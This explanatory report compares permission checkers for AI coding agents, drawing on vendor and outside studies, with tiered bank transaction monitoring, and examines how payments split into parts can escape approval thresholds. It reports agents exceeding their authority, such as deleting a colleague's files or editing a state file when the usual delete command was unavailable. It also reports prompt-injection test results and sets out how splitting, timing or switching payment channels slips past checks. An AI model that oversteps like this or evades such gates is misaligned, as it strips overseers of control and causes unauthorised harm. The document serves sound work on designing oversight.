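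Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection with 72 scenarios, each run ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, whereas 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. The test was a poor measure of auto mode's checker, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Claude models with the checker switched off. With OpenAI's sandbox and checker both off, 19.03% of the attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, so together the two prevented more than two-thirds of them. Anthropic commissioned this test too, and OpenAI updated Auto-review soon afterwards.

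In Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, serious unrequested harm appeared in 2.4% of auto-mode sessions and 6.3% of manually approved ones. Serious harm meant at least 7 out of 10 on a severity scale, the level of deleting rows from a live database. This comparison comes closer to showing whether less harm happens, which is what a company wants to know.

The published percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions were flagged in each mode. If its systems flagged, for example, 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 1,000 auto-mode sessions, the percentages would imply about 0.6 seriously harmful sessions per 1,000 with manual approval and 0.7 with auto mode, which reverses the ranking. These flagging rates are invented, and the real ones may well favour auto mode. But without the real rates, the comparison can't establish that auto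 mode reduces harm per session.

### What outside researchers found

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests that left the limits of the user's permission unclear. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests for everyday technical work: cancelling jobs, restarting services, and deleting old files or branches. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised (95% confidence interval: 74% to 87%).

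BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the study, reports that the system stopped 27 of 142 unauthorised actions. Of the 115 that got through, 51 were edits to files in the project folder, which auto mode allows without a check. The checker reviewed the other 91 unauthorised actions and let 64 of them through, or 70%. Having it review the edits too would therefore have stopped only a minority of them, unless it was better at judging edits than commands.

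Agents often made these edits because the usual command was unavailable. When an agent couldn't run the tool for deleting old files, it changed the file that recorded the system's state, which had the same effect but looked like ordinary programming. Auto mode missed 92.9% of the unauthorised actions in that group of tasks. Real projects don't always keep such records in the project folder, so the share of harmful edits may be much lower elsewhere.

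One weakness of the study is that an AI model labelled the actions, with some checking by people. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same 128 requests in November but labelled actions with a program that compared each target against a list of permitted ones. Claude Code's checker approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions that reached it, Codex's approved 93%, and that of Qwen Code, a similar product from Alibaba, approved 80%.

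Miss rates alone don't show whether a checker can distinguish bad actions from acceptable ones. A checker that blocked a random third of all actions would miss 67% of the bad ones, so the useful comparison is between the share of bad actions a checker blocks and the share of acceptable actions it blocks.

| Test | Blocked, of actions to stop | Blocked, of acceptable actions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's March test of auto mode | 83% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
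| Ji and colleagues, only actions the checker saw | 30% of 91 | 32% of 69 |
| Yang and colleagues, Claude Code | 46% of 24 | 37% of 52 |
| Yang and colleagues, Codex | 7% of 84 | 10% of 116 |
| Yang and colleagues, Qwen Code | 20% of 35 | 31% of 49 |

In the outside tests, the checkers blocked acceptable actions about as often as unauthorised ones. Yang and colleagues found no statistically significant differences. The samples are small and the verdicts are unstable. For example, the same 24 Claude Code actions produced 13, 10 and 16 misses on three occasions. Even so, none of these results shows the wide separation found in Anthropic's own test.

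### The limits nobody stated

In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of ticket numbers. The correct answer is to delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't include that rule. The agent proposes to delete a colleague's files, and the checker approves. Yang and colleagues found that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule like this, which appeared in neither the request nor the tool outputs.

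Counting these as misses seems fair, even though no reviewer could have known the rule. A careful person might have asked whose files they were before deleting them. Anthropic's checker is also supposed to treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so a deletion whose targets the agent had inferred from a vague request should have looked doubtful.

To find out how much the missing rules mattered, Yang and colleagues had the checkers judge the same actions again, with and without a sentence added to each request. One such sentence limited the deletion to files in the development environment that belonged to a particular user and component.

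| Product | Misses, limits unstated | Misses, limits stated | False blocks, limits unstated | False blocks, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Missed dangerous actions and false blocks both fell. Making a checker stricter normally reduces misses but increases false blocks, whereas a clear rule helps it recognise both permitted and forbidden actions.

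Using a stronger model didn't have this effect. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer any of the second-stage questions and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict. On a set of 224 acceptable actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

More information helped the checkers only when they were also told the agent's limits. For example, knowing that a file belongs to a colleague helps only if the checker also knows that the colleague's files are off limits. Yang and colleagues tested nine models with the same procedure and pooled the results. With the original requests, the miss rate was 58% by default, 62% when the models could read tool results, and 59% when they also saw each target's current owner and status. With the limits stated, the rates were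 9%, 2% and 1%.

A checker that can't see tool results can miss unauthorised actions. For example, a command to cancel a job may give only the job's number, while the owner's name appears only in an earlier result. The models missed 60% of unauthorised cancellations when the limits were stated but the results were hidden, and 4% when the results were visible. Anthropic accepts some misses of this kind to keep attackers' text away from its checker. However, Claude Code now lets a company's own software attach a note to a tool result for the checker to read, so the company could supply the job owner's name without showing the checker the rest of the result.

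Stating the limits also changed what the agents tried to do. When the three products repeated all 128 tasks with the extra sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code. Writing down the limits may therefore help more than improving the checker.

Yang and colleagues took their sentences from the answer key, so every rule was complete and correct. Real users will do less well, because a busy manager will forget some rules. All the requests were also honest, so the study doesn't show how well the checkers would work against an attacker who had read the rules.

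### Why 17% and 81% can both be right

Somebody had recognised each of Anthropic's 52 overeager actions as wrong. In its study of 1,053 testers, Anthropic deliberately made the dangerous command obvious. AmPermBench instead contains actions that would be routine if the target belonged to the user. For example, a command that deletes a folder of old test results looks the same whoever owns the folder.

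A company needs to know how often an agent attempts out-of-scope actions, as well as how often the checker misses them, to estimate how many unauthorised changes to expect. Claude Code's checker missed 54% of out-of-scope actions in the November study, but only 13 of the 128 tasks ended with an unauthorised change, because the agent proposed few such actions. Codex's agent proposed more, and 54 of its tasks ended with an unauthorised change. When a request named its targets directly, Claude Code and Codex proposed no out-of-scope actions, and Qwen Code proposed them for 3% of requests.

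False blocks can also be rare per action but common per session. At a false-block rate of 0.4% per action, a session with 26 checked actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false block. Gusto, a payroll software company that uses auto mode, sees a denial in about 10% of its sessions. Some of those denials are presumably correct, but the figure is consistent with a low error rate per action.

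The studies also differ in how they treat actions that skip review. Trębacz and colleagues exclude everything that happens inside the sandbox from the checker's results, whereas the 81% for AmPermBench includes edits that the checker never saw. Yang and colleagues made Codex submit commands that change something for review, even when the commands ran inside the sandbox. Many of those commands would ordinarily have run without review, so the 93% measures the checker's judgment, not the product's normal coverage.

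Some users run agents without a checker. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Most commonly, the user had given Codex full access, with neither the sandbox nor Auto-review running. The model tried to set up a temporary directory and mistakenly deleted the user's home directory, where people keep most of their files. A more accurate checker would not have prevented those deletions, because no checker was running.

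### What newer versions have changed

Ji and colleagues tested auto mode with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also ran the checker in Anthropic's March results. In late November 2026, Anthropic's *Permission modes* listed Claude Sonnet 5 as the default checker. By then auto mode was also the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, with exceptions such as organisations that handle health data under American privacy law.

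Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code now looks up whether any such work exists and passes the result to the checker. But edits in the project folder still skip the checker, except edits to protected files, so the gap that Ji and colleagues found remains. Users' narrow rules can also let through a command with a destructive option that nobody anticipated. A company can close this second gap with a setting that sends nearly every shell command to the checker, which adds a short delay to each.

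OpenAI's April figures come from GPT-5.4 Thinking, while the version of Codex that Yang and colleagues tested used GPT-5.6 Luna as its checker. *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an August update that introduced safer review defaults for models with strong hacking skills. The November study used later releases of both products than any of the companies' own published tests, so it is the best guide to current behaviour on ambiguous requests. It isn't evidence of progress since April, because the fall from 70% to 54% for Claude Code compares different agents, labels and actions.

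### Stakes and authorisation

An action is authorised if someone entitled to allow it has done so, whatever its stakes. The accounts agent can encounter both high-stakes and low-stakes actions, with or without authorisation.

| | Authorised | Not authorised |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | Pay a $40 bill that the manager listed | Pay a $40 bill from a supplier the manager told it to skip |
| High stakes | Pay a $400,000 bill after both approvals | Pay a $400,000 bill because an email asked for it |

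A checker that looks only for danger will stop both payments in the bottom row and allow both in the top row, so it gets half of them wrong.

The deployed checkers seem to be better at judging stakes. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its checker had identified the danger but misread the user's consent. For instance, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), the checker took this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. In AmPermBench, the miss rate fell from 94% to 78% as the agent's target widened from a single object to a broad group, according to BestHub. In riskier settings, the false-block rate rose from 9% to 35%. The checker was reacting to how dangerous an action looked, whether or not the user had allowed it.

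Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, found a similar pattern in office, travel and banking tasks. They offered auto mode calls that a task didn't need, from an idle look at an account balance to a payment to a stranger. It allowed 54% of these calls when each counted equally, but 30% when the more harmful ones counted for more, so it was stricter where the stakes were higher. Four other defences allowed only 8% to 13% on the weighted measure. They also interfered more with legitimate work, whereas auto mode refused at most 8 of 316 calls that the agent was entitled to make. (An unneeded call isn't always a forbidden one, so these percentages aren't miss rates.)

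The checker gives a lot of weight to the user's word. Sharma and colleagues put each test call in the agent's background instructions, but when they put the same instruction in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every call. That is reasonable when a programmer is working on their own files. In an accounts department, however, the clerk who types the request may have no authority to approve a $400,000 payment, and a checker that treats the clerk's message as permission would allow it.

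Codex's checker rates authorisation and risk separately, which makes its mistakes easier to trace. With the original requests, it rated 74 of the 84 out-of-scope actions as authorised. After Yang and colleagues stated the limits, it correctly rated 76 of them as poorly authorised. It blocked all 46 of those that it rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. Its explanations for 15 of those 16 approvals mentioned that the action was reversible or small in scope.

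That reasoning is sound when the user has said nothing either way, because an agent that needed explicit permission for every trivial step would bring back the prompts that people click through. But here the manager had said not to pay this supplier, and that applied even though the payment was only $40.

It makes more sense to require more explicit permission for higher-stakes actions, and to let a stated prohibition block an action at any stakes. Claude Code's settings allow something close to this. Anthropic lets a user's explicit request override some rules but not others, such as the built-in rule against leaking data. To override a rule, the request has to name what makes the action dangerous. For example, permission to force-push, which can overwrite shared history, isn't enough unless the user names the branch.

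A standing instruction could authorise the accounts agent to make payments of up to $100 to suppliers on a list. A $400,000 payment would still need both approvals, each given for that exact payment. No instruction from the clerk should allow a payment to a supplier on the excluded list.

The company should keep these limits in Claude Code's settings file rather than only in the conversation. Claude Code's checker enforces an instruction such as "don't push", but it rereads the conversation each time to find it. In a long session, Claude Code shortens earlier messages to save space, which can remove the instruction. A rule in the settings file that denies the action stays in force and applies before the checker runs.

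## What have banks learned from tiered transaction monitoring?

A standing rule that lets an accounts agent pay bills of up to $100 is a small version of the tiered monitoring American banks have done for half a century. Banks handle too many transactions for anyone to examine each one, so federal law requires them to report large cash transactions, watch for suspicious activity and monitor riskier customers more closely. Auditors and courts have examined how well this works, and few other systems of tiered oversight have such a long public record.

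### How the American system works

The Treasury set the main threshold in 1972. A bank that takes in or pays out more than $10,000 in cash for one customer in a day must file a currency transaction report, which records who carried the money, who owned it and the amount. Banks send these reports to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), where investigators can search them. Filing one doesn't accuse the customer of anything, and a furniture shop that deposits $15,000 in cash every Friday will be reported every week.

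A suspicious activity report depends on the bank's judgment instead. FinCEN (2025), in guidance issued with four banking regulators, explains that a bank must file one when a transaction involves at least $5,000 and the bank has reason to suspect, for example, that the customer arranged it to avoid a cash report. Banks must also verify who their customers are and keep watching their accounts. They should watch riskier customers more closely, so a currency exchange near the border would get more attention than a retired teacher's savings account.

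| Safeguard | What triggers it | What the bank does |
|---|---|---|
| Cash report | More than $10,000 in cash in one business day | Reports the people and amounts, however innocent they look |
| Suspicion report | At least $5,000 and a reason for suspicion | Reports what looks wrong, usually within 30 days of noticing it |
| Customer checks | The customer's level of risk | Verifies identity and monitors the account more or less closely |

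A bank files the cash report even when the teller notices nothing suspicious, and the suspicion report can catch a $6,000 deposit below the cash threshold. A company could use similar overlapping controls on its accounts agent, with a fixed payment limit, a permission checker that looks for odd requests below the limit, and tighter limits for new suppliers.

### Adding up deposits

Someone with $18,000 in cash can try to avoid a report by making two deposits of $9,000. In 1987 the Treasury began requiring banks to add related transactions together, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office. The current rule, *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and total more than $10,000 in or out during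 one business day. Transactions at all of the bank's domestic branches count together. Weekend deposits count towards the next business day, so $6,000 on Saturday and $5,000 on Monday add up to $11,000.

Deciding which transactions to add together is hard. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012) gives the example of a person who deposits $5,000 in their own account and later that day deposits $6,000 in their employer's. The bank must report $11,000 if it knows that the same person made both deposits, even though the money belongs to two parties. Two companies with the same owner normally count as separate. But if they share an address and keep moving money between their accounts, the bank may decide that they are really one business and add their deposits together.

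A bank can add up only the transactions it knows about. In a case put to FinCEN, a customer gave $7,000 in cash to one agent of a money-transfer company and $7,000 to another on the same day, both for the same recipient. Neither agent knew of the other payment, so only the parent company could see that the customer had sent $14,000.

To add up transactions, a bank must also collect information on small ones before it knows whether they will matter. Among the banks that GAO interviewed, some recorded who made each cash deposit, one large bank started at $500, and three others recorded nothing about the person until a transaction passed $10,000. The bank that started at $500 said that it often collected details it never needed.

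An accounts agent's tool gateway already logs every payment, however small, so this part costs a company much less than it costs a bank. The company still has to choose how to group the payments when adding them up. Totals for each destination account can show that five invoices from apparently different suppliers all lead to one account, while a daily total of all the agent's payments will mostly detect busy days. Banks have had trouble with totals that are too broad. One bank told GAO about cash reports naming more than 750 parties, and investigators said that large combined reports can mix unrelated transactions and make the money harder to trace.

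The length of the period over which banks total cash deposits also matters. A customer who deposits $9,500 on Monday and $9,500 on Tuesday has banked $19,000 without triggering a cash report. The law separately makes it a crime to split deposits to evade the report.

### The law against structuring

Structuring means breaking up financial transactions to stay below a reporting threshold. Congress banned it in 1986, and the current ban is in the U.S. Code's *§ 5324. Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or up to ten if the person also breaks another law or takes part in a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year. Splitting up deposits to avoid a report is illegal even if the money doesn't come from crime.

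In the best-known case, Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 playing blackjack at a casino in Reno, Nevada, in October 1988 and came back a week later with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him it had to report cash transactions above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque without a report. It lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks. The banks also had to report large cash transactions, so Ratzlaf bought a cheque for less than $10,000 at each of several banks. The 1987 rule would not have caught this, because each bank knew about only one purchase.

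A jury convicted Ratzlaf, but the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf et ux. v. United States* (1994) reversed the conviction by five votes to four. The statute at that time punished only people who broke the law "willfully", so the majority held that prosecutors had to prove Ratzlaf knew structuring was illegal, not merely that he meant to avoid the reports. Justice Ginsburg's opinion describes a small business owner who brings $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once a week, to reduce her risk of a tax audit. The majority didn't think such conduct was so obviously wrong that anyone would know it was a crime.

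The decision disrupted many prosecutions, because investigators had rarely gathered evidence of what defendants knew about the law. According to *2033. Structuring*, part of the U.S. Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors, Congress removed the willfulness requirement in September of the same year. Prosecutors now only have to show that the person acted to avoid the reports. The business owner in Ginsburg's example would be guilty today, but a baker who deposits $9,500 twice a week because that is what the bakery earns would not.

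The two sets of deposits look identical on a bank statement, so an amount just below the threshold is a poor test on its own. Under FinCEN's 2025 guidance, a transaction or series of transactions near $10,000 is not enough to require a suspicion report. The bank also needs some reason to think that the customer is avoiding the rule. The guidance says that structuring can involve any amount, several banks and several days, so a bank that looks only for deposits of $9,900 will miss cases.

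Many bank representatives told GAO that customers who dislike giving personal details for the form sometimes cancel a large transaction or break it into smaller ones. Breaking it up, known as structuring, may be a crime, and the bank has to report it even if the customer only wanted privacy. Banks and other institutions reported more than 900,000 instances of structuring a year from 2019 to 2023.

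A company watching an accounts agent can avoid most of this difficulty. A $99 software subscription under a $100 limit is no more suspicious than the baker's deposits, and stopping every such payment would produce a lot of false blocks. But the company doesn't have to prove a purpose before it acts. It can simply add up the payments and require approval once the total is too high, whether the agent split a bill deliberately, by mistake or because the supplier sent it in parts. (The next section examines how splitting works with agents.)

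### 167 million reports

GAO counted about 167 million cash reports in the ten fiscal years to 2023. Law enforcement agencies had accessed roughly 9 million of them (about 5.4%) through FinCEN's main search portal. Several agencies also keep copies in their own systems. GAO found that in 2023 alone, agencies accessed less than 3% of the ten years' reports through the portal and those systems combined.

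These figures are only a rough measure of use. An investigator can read the main details of a report in a list of search results without opening it, which leaves no record. But the portal also counts a report as accessed if someone downloads it in a batch of 5,000 and never looks at it. A report can also sit unread for years and then help in a case, so keeping a database to search means keeping some reports that go unused. Even so, by 2023 agencies had used the portal to access only 7.6% of the reports filed in 2014.

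FinCEN estimated that a cash report takes about eight minutes to file, which GAO calculated would cost about $3.40. Many banks thought this was too low, and some estimated $10 to $81 per report. Institutions filed 20.9 million cash reports in 2023, so the annual cost would be about $71 million by FinCEN's estimate, but $209 million to $1.7 billion by those banks' estimates. Only a few banks gave the higher figures, and their costs may not be typical.

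The benefits are even harder to value. About 91% of the agencies in GAO's survey called cash reports important to their investigations or prosecutions. Yet the only agency with good figures on results, the tax service's criminal investigation arm, traced an average of about 35 new cases a year to them. Most agencies use cash reports to add details to cases they already have. An estimated 90% could have used suspicion reports instead, and 64% said doing so would have been about as efficient.

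Some suspicion reports exist only because banks must also report large cash transactions. Officials from most of the agencies that GAO interviewed said that criminals know about the cash threshold and change their behaviour to avoid it, and many said that these changes make the criminals easier to catch. A dealer who could deposit $50,000 without a report would not need to split it into six suspicious deposits. If the Treasury abolished cash reports, agencies would also lose some of the suspicion reports they plan to use instead.

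The amount of a transaction turned out to be a weak guide to whether anyone would want the report.

| Cash reports | Share that agencies accessed in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Over $50,000 | 3.4% |
| Under $50,000 | 2.2% |
| From money services businesses, such as cheque cashers | 9.8% |
| From banks and credit unions | 2.7% |

The first two rows cover reports filed over ten years and the last two cover five, so comparisons are fairer within each pair. Agencies accessed reports from money services businesses more than three times as often as those from banks and credit unions. The gap between reports of large and small amounts was much smaller. Reports involving petrol stations were among the least used, at 1.5%, and several federal agencies supported exempting more such businesses.

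Banks can already exempt some customers from reporting, but they often don't. Large and regional banks told GAO that documenting an exemption and reviewing it every year takes more time and carries more legal risk than continuing to file reports that nobody is likely to read. Smaller banks said that few of their customers qualified. The same thing could happen with AI agents. If moving a harmless action to a lower tier requires a long form and a signature from someone who will take the blame for any mistake, staff will probably keep approving the action each time instead.

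A company can apply GAO's method to its own middle tier. It can count how many notices about $40 payments anyone opens, and how many of those lead someone to query or cancel a payment. If the finance team opens 3% of the notices, they do little to stop bad payments while there is still time to cancel, though they may help an investigator later.

### Thresholds that stay still

The Treasury has never adjusted the $10,000 threshold for inflation. GAO calculated that $10,000 in 1972 was worth about $72,880 in 2023, so the threshold is now about a seventh of its original value in real terms. A threshold that had kept up with prices would have cut the number of cash reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014. The extra reports came from inflation rather than a decision that the government needed them.

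GAO recommended reducing the number of unused reports, perhaps by raising the threshold, and FinCEN agreed. The tax investigators objected that a higher threshold would seriously harm their work, and GAO's figures partly support them. A threshold of $20,000 would have removed 65% of the reports filed in 2023. But agencies accessed more reports for amounts up to $20,000 than for larger amounts, because there were so many of them, so that threshold would also remove more than half of the reports that investigators look at. Whether that matters depends on how often the same information is available from another source.

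Changing the reporting threshold affects suspicion reports less than cash reports. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) cites a FinCEN analysis which found that doubling both thresholds in 2018 would have led banks to file 65% fewer cash reports but only 21% fewer suspicion reports.

FinCEN has recently lowered some thresholds. In March 2025 it ordered money services businesses in seven counties along the Mexican border to report cash transactions above $200. It later raised the figure to $1,000 and changed the areas, but courts in California and Texas blocked enforcement for the businesses that had sued. An appeals court upheld the California injunction by two votes to one, according to *9th Circuit upholds injunction against cash transaction reporting order* (2026) by The Identity Project, an advocacy group that opposes the order. The group says the majority found that FinCEN had skipped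 the required public consultation and failed to consider the effect on the businesses, which would probably have to close. Their customers could avoid the reports by going to the next county.

That last point applies to any gate that covers only one way of taking an action. If a company requires approval for payments through its banking tool but not for purchases on a corporate card, an agent may start using the card to finish its task, without intending to evade the rule.

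The $1,000 threshold remains in use elsewhere. Blankenship (2026) reports in *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* that a new order took effect on September 3, 2026, in parts of eight counties in Texas and New Mexico, and runs until March 1, 2027. It covers transactions from $1,000 to $10,000, and the ordinary rule applies above that. The end date is useful because it forces FinCEN to decide whether it still wants the reports.

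In another failed attempt to lower a threshold, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve proposed in 2020 that financial institutions keep records on international transfers of $250 or more, instead of $3,000. They withdrew the plan on November 9, 2026, leaving the threshold at $3,000, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026).

PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that the Treasury is considering higher thresholds for cash reports and suspicious activity reports, and may take into account how long a bank has known a customer. Considering the length of the relationship seems reasonable for cash deposits, where a long record shows what is normal. It would be riskier for an accounts agent's dealings with suppliers, because the scam in which a criminal sends new bank details works when the company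 has trusted the real supplier for years. A long relationship should therefore never lower the oversight tier for a change to a supplier's bank details.

An agent's payment limit can go out of date much faster than the Treasury's threshold did. Suppose a company lets its agent make payments of up to $100 without approval. If the agent makes 200 of these payments a month now and 2,000 a month a year later, the most the company could lose in a month rises from $20,000 to $200,000, even though the limit hasn't changed. The company should review the limit on a fixed date and whenever the number of payments changes.

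### Europe's running totals

European law normally requires banks to make payers prove their identity in two ways, for example with a card and a PIN, or a phone and a fingerprint. The European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2018/389 lets banks skip this for small payments, but limits both the size of each payment and how much can build up across them.

| Type of payment | Limit for each payment | Running limit since the payer last proved their identity |
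|---|---|---|
| Contactless payment in a shop | €50 | €150 in total, or five payments |
| Small online payment | €30 | €100 in total, or five payments |

To decide when a contactless card needs a PIN, the bank can count either the money spent or the number of payments. A thief who steals the card can spend at most about €200 before needing the PIN if the bank counts the money, or €250 if it counts the payments. If the only limit were €50 per payment, the thief could keep tapping the card until the owner noticed or the account was empty.

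The European count restarts only when the payer proves who they are, so a thief gains nothing by waiting a day. The American cash rule starts a new count each business day, which is why the $9,500 deposits on Monday and Tuesday produce no cash report. The European method is attractive for an agent that works day and night. The company could let the agent make small payments until they total $1,000, then require a person to review them before the count restarts.

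A separate exemption for online payments ties the limit to measured fraud. A payment company can skip the identity check for card payments of up to €100 that show no signs of fraud if its fraud rate for such payments is at most 0.13%. The maximum rate falls to 0.06% for a €250 limit and 0.01% for a €500 limit. If the company's fraud rate stays too high for two quarters in a row, it must stop using the exemption at that level. The higher limits therefore go to companies whose checks have been working. But the fraud rate rises only after money has been lost, so this approach suits small, frequent losses better than rare, large ones.

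### TD Bank's blind spot

In October 2024 TD Bank, the American arm of a large Canadian bank, pleaded guilty to conspiracy charges that included money laundering. It and its American parent company agreed to pay about $3 billion to settle with the Justice Department and regulators. According to the department's announcement, the bank's automated monitoring left out most cheques, several other types of transaction, and every domestic transfer through the clearing network that carries most American payroll and bill payments. About $18.3 trillion in transactions, 92% of the bank's volume, went unmonitored from January 2018 to April 2024.

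Exempting a whole type of transaction can be sensible. Most payroll transfers are harmless, and a bank that examined them as closely as foreign wires would waste a lot of effort. But TD Bank exempted so much that the transactions it monitored were a poor guide to the rest. Few alerts could have meant either that the bank had few criminal customers or that its software wasn't checking their transactions.

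The simplest remedy is to measure the share of transactions and of money that passes through each check. A random sample of the exempt types can provide evidence of what they contain. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 500 exempt transfers would have looked clearly suspicious to a trained investigator. A sample of 1,000 would have had about an 86% chance of including at least one, and the bank could have repeated the exercise every month. Because laundering is often visible only across many transfers, the investigator would need to look at the account behind each sampled transfer.

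Sampling would not have fixed all of the bank's failures. Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank between 2019 and 2023. One of them deposited large amounts of cash over the counter and gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards to keep processing its transactions. Employees filed cash reports that failed to identify the person making the deposits. The reporting rules covered these transactions and employees saw them, so the failure lay with employees who had reasons not to act.

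Some types of action by coding agents are already exempt from checks too, such as edits to files in the project folder, which Claude Code's checker mostly skips. A company that relies on such an exemption should calculate what share of its agent's changes goes unchecked, and examine some of those unchecked changes.

### Citibank's $894 million mistake

In August 2020 Citibank was handling a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. After three people approved the transaction, the bank also sent them almost $894 million of its own money, enough to repay the principal about three years early.

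A federal trial court in New York explained how this happened in its February 2021 findings. The bank's software couldn't easily make the interest payment that Citibank wanted, so staff entered the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, meaning to send the principal to an internal account. To keep the principal inside the bank, they had to enter that account in three fields, but they filled in only one. A contractor entered the details, a second contractor checked them and a Citibank manager gave the final approval. All three wrongly believed that one field was enough.

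A fourth or fifth approver with the same training would probably have made the same mistake. The approvers also saw the settings but not what those settings would do. Before the payment went out, the software showed a warning that funds would leave the bank and a prompt to continue, but it didn't give the amount. Everyone expected to send $7.8 million in interest, so the warning looked correct.

A better screen would have shown something like "Leaving the bank today: $901.7 million. Interest due: $7.8 million." Nobody would need to understand the software to notice that one figure is more than a hundred times the other. A program could make the comparison as well, and refuse to send a payment that differed so much from the interest due. For an accounts agent, the approval request should likewise show where the money will go and how much will leave in total, because a manager who sees only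 a list of tool settings has little chance of noticing that one is missing. (This also supports having two approvers check different things, as the scheme for the top tier does.)

Citibank's staff found the mistake the next morning and asked for the money back. Some lenders returned it, but others kept about $500 million, arguing that Revlon owed them the money anyway. The trial court ruled in their favour, but an appeals court reversed the ruling in September 2022. Although the review caught the error quickly, the bank needed two years of litigation to establish that it could recover the rest. A company therefore can't assume a payment is reversible just because it checks its accounts every morning.

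### Where the comparison with banks weakens

Banks provide better evidence of what monitoring costs than of how much it catches. Nobody knows how much laundering banks miss, so nobody can calculate a catch rate like those Anthropic measured with planted commands. GAO found that FinCEN had no performance goals specific to cash reports, and that only about 13% of law enforcement agencies tracked how they used the reports. Under FinCEN's 2025 guidance, a bank doesn't have to record why it decided not to file a suspicion report, which saves work but makes wrong decisions harder to study. Banks haven't learned how much their monitoring catches in decades of doing it, but a company with an agent should be able to learn this within months by planting test payments and keeping a record of every decision.

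Money also has a common unit, so deposits of $5,000 and $6,000 add up to $11,000. There is no obvious way to add one deleted file, two emails to customers and a look at a patient's record. Converting them all to points would bring back the problem with adding up ratings. Europe's alternative of counting payments is easier to apply to agents, since a company can count the customer records an agent has read since a person last checked its work. But a count treats every record as equal, so it works best within one kind of action.

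The law against structuring depends partly on fear of prison. Some bank customers presumably don't split deposits because they know it can be a crime. An agent can't go to prison, and it may misread a written warning in its instructions, or an attacker may override the warning. But a company has more control over its agent than a bank has over its customers. Ratzlaf could go from one bank to the next, and none of them could see the others' records. A company can route every payment through one gateway and refuse any that would exceed the total allowed, so it has less need of deterrence.

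The difference in timing may matter most. Banks stop some payments in advance, such as card purchases that look fraudulent, but their reports on cash transactions and suspicious activity mostly help investigators after the money has moved. A bank normally has 30 days to file a suspicious activity report, and up to 60 if it can't identify a suspect. That can be soon enough for an investigation that will last years. An accounts agent could make thousands of payments in 30 days, so the program that keeps its running total must have the total up to date before each payment goes out and be able to stop the payment.

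## Can a large action escape notice by being split into small ones?

Suppose a company requires a person to approve any payment above $10,000, and its accounts agent has a $48,000 invoice to pay. A single payment would wait for approval, but five payments of $9,600 would each fall under the threshold, so the agent could pay the full invoice without anyone reviewing it.

A running total deals with the simplest kind of splitting. If the payment gateway adds up what the agent has sent to the supplier's account in the past 24 hours, the second $9,600 payment brings the total to $19,200 and has to wait for review, but the first has already gone through. A running total can therefore limit the amount that escapes review to about the size of the threshold, but can't reduce that amount to zero.

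The parts can also be weeks apart, so that the total never builds up. They can come from several agents or go to several accounts, so that no single total includes them all. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that let agents pay one another, points out that individually valid payments can together still exceed the intended limit through repetition, fragmentation or timing. Colluding agents can also divide the payments among several identities.

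### How far back should the total go?

The aggregation window is the period over which the gateway totals separate payments before it applies the threshold. The table shows which of the five parts a $10,000 limit would stop if the window always covers the most recent day, week or month.

| Gap between parts | 1-day window | 7-day window | 30-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | Second part | Second part | Second part |
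| Two days | None | Second part | Second part |
| Ten days | None | None | Second part |
| Five weeks | None | None | None |

If a payment were split into five parts sent five weeks apart, the last part would go out 20 weeks after the first. Most suppliers want their money sooner than that, so an agent that is only trying to pay a bill on time couldn't wait that long, though a patient thief could.

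A longer window also stops more ordinary payments. A supplier that bills $3,000 a week passes $10,000 with its fourth payment in a 30-day window, and from then on every payment to it would need approval. The company can avoid this by setting a higher limit for the longer window, such as $10,000 in a day and $25,000 in 30 days, which keeps the weekly supplier under both limits. Five parts of $9,600 at ten-day intervals reach $28,800 with the third part, so the gateway still stops them, but later than it would with a $10,000 limit over 30 days.

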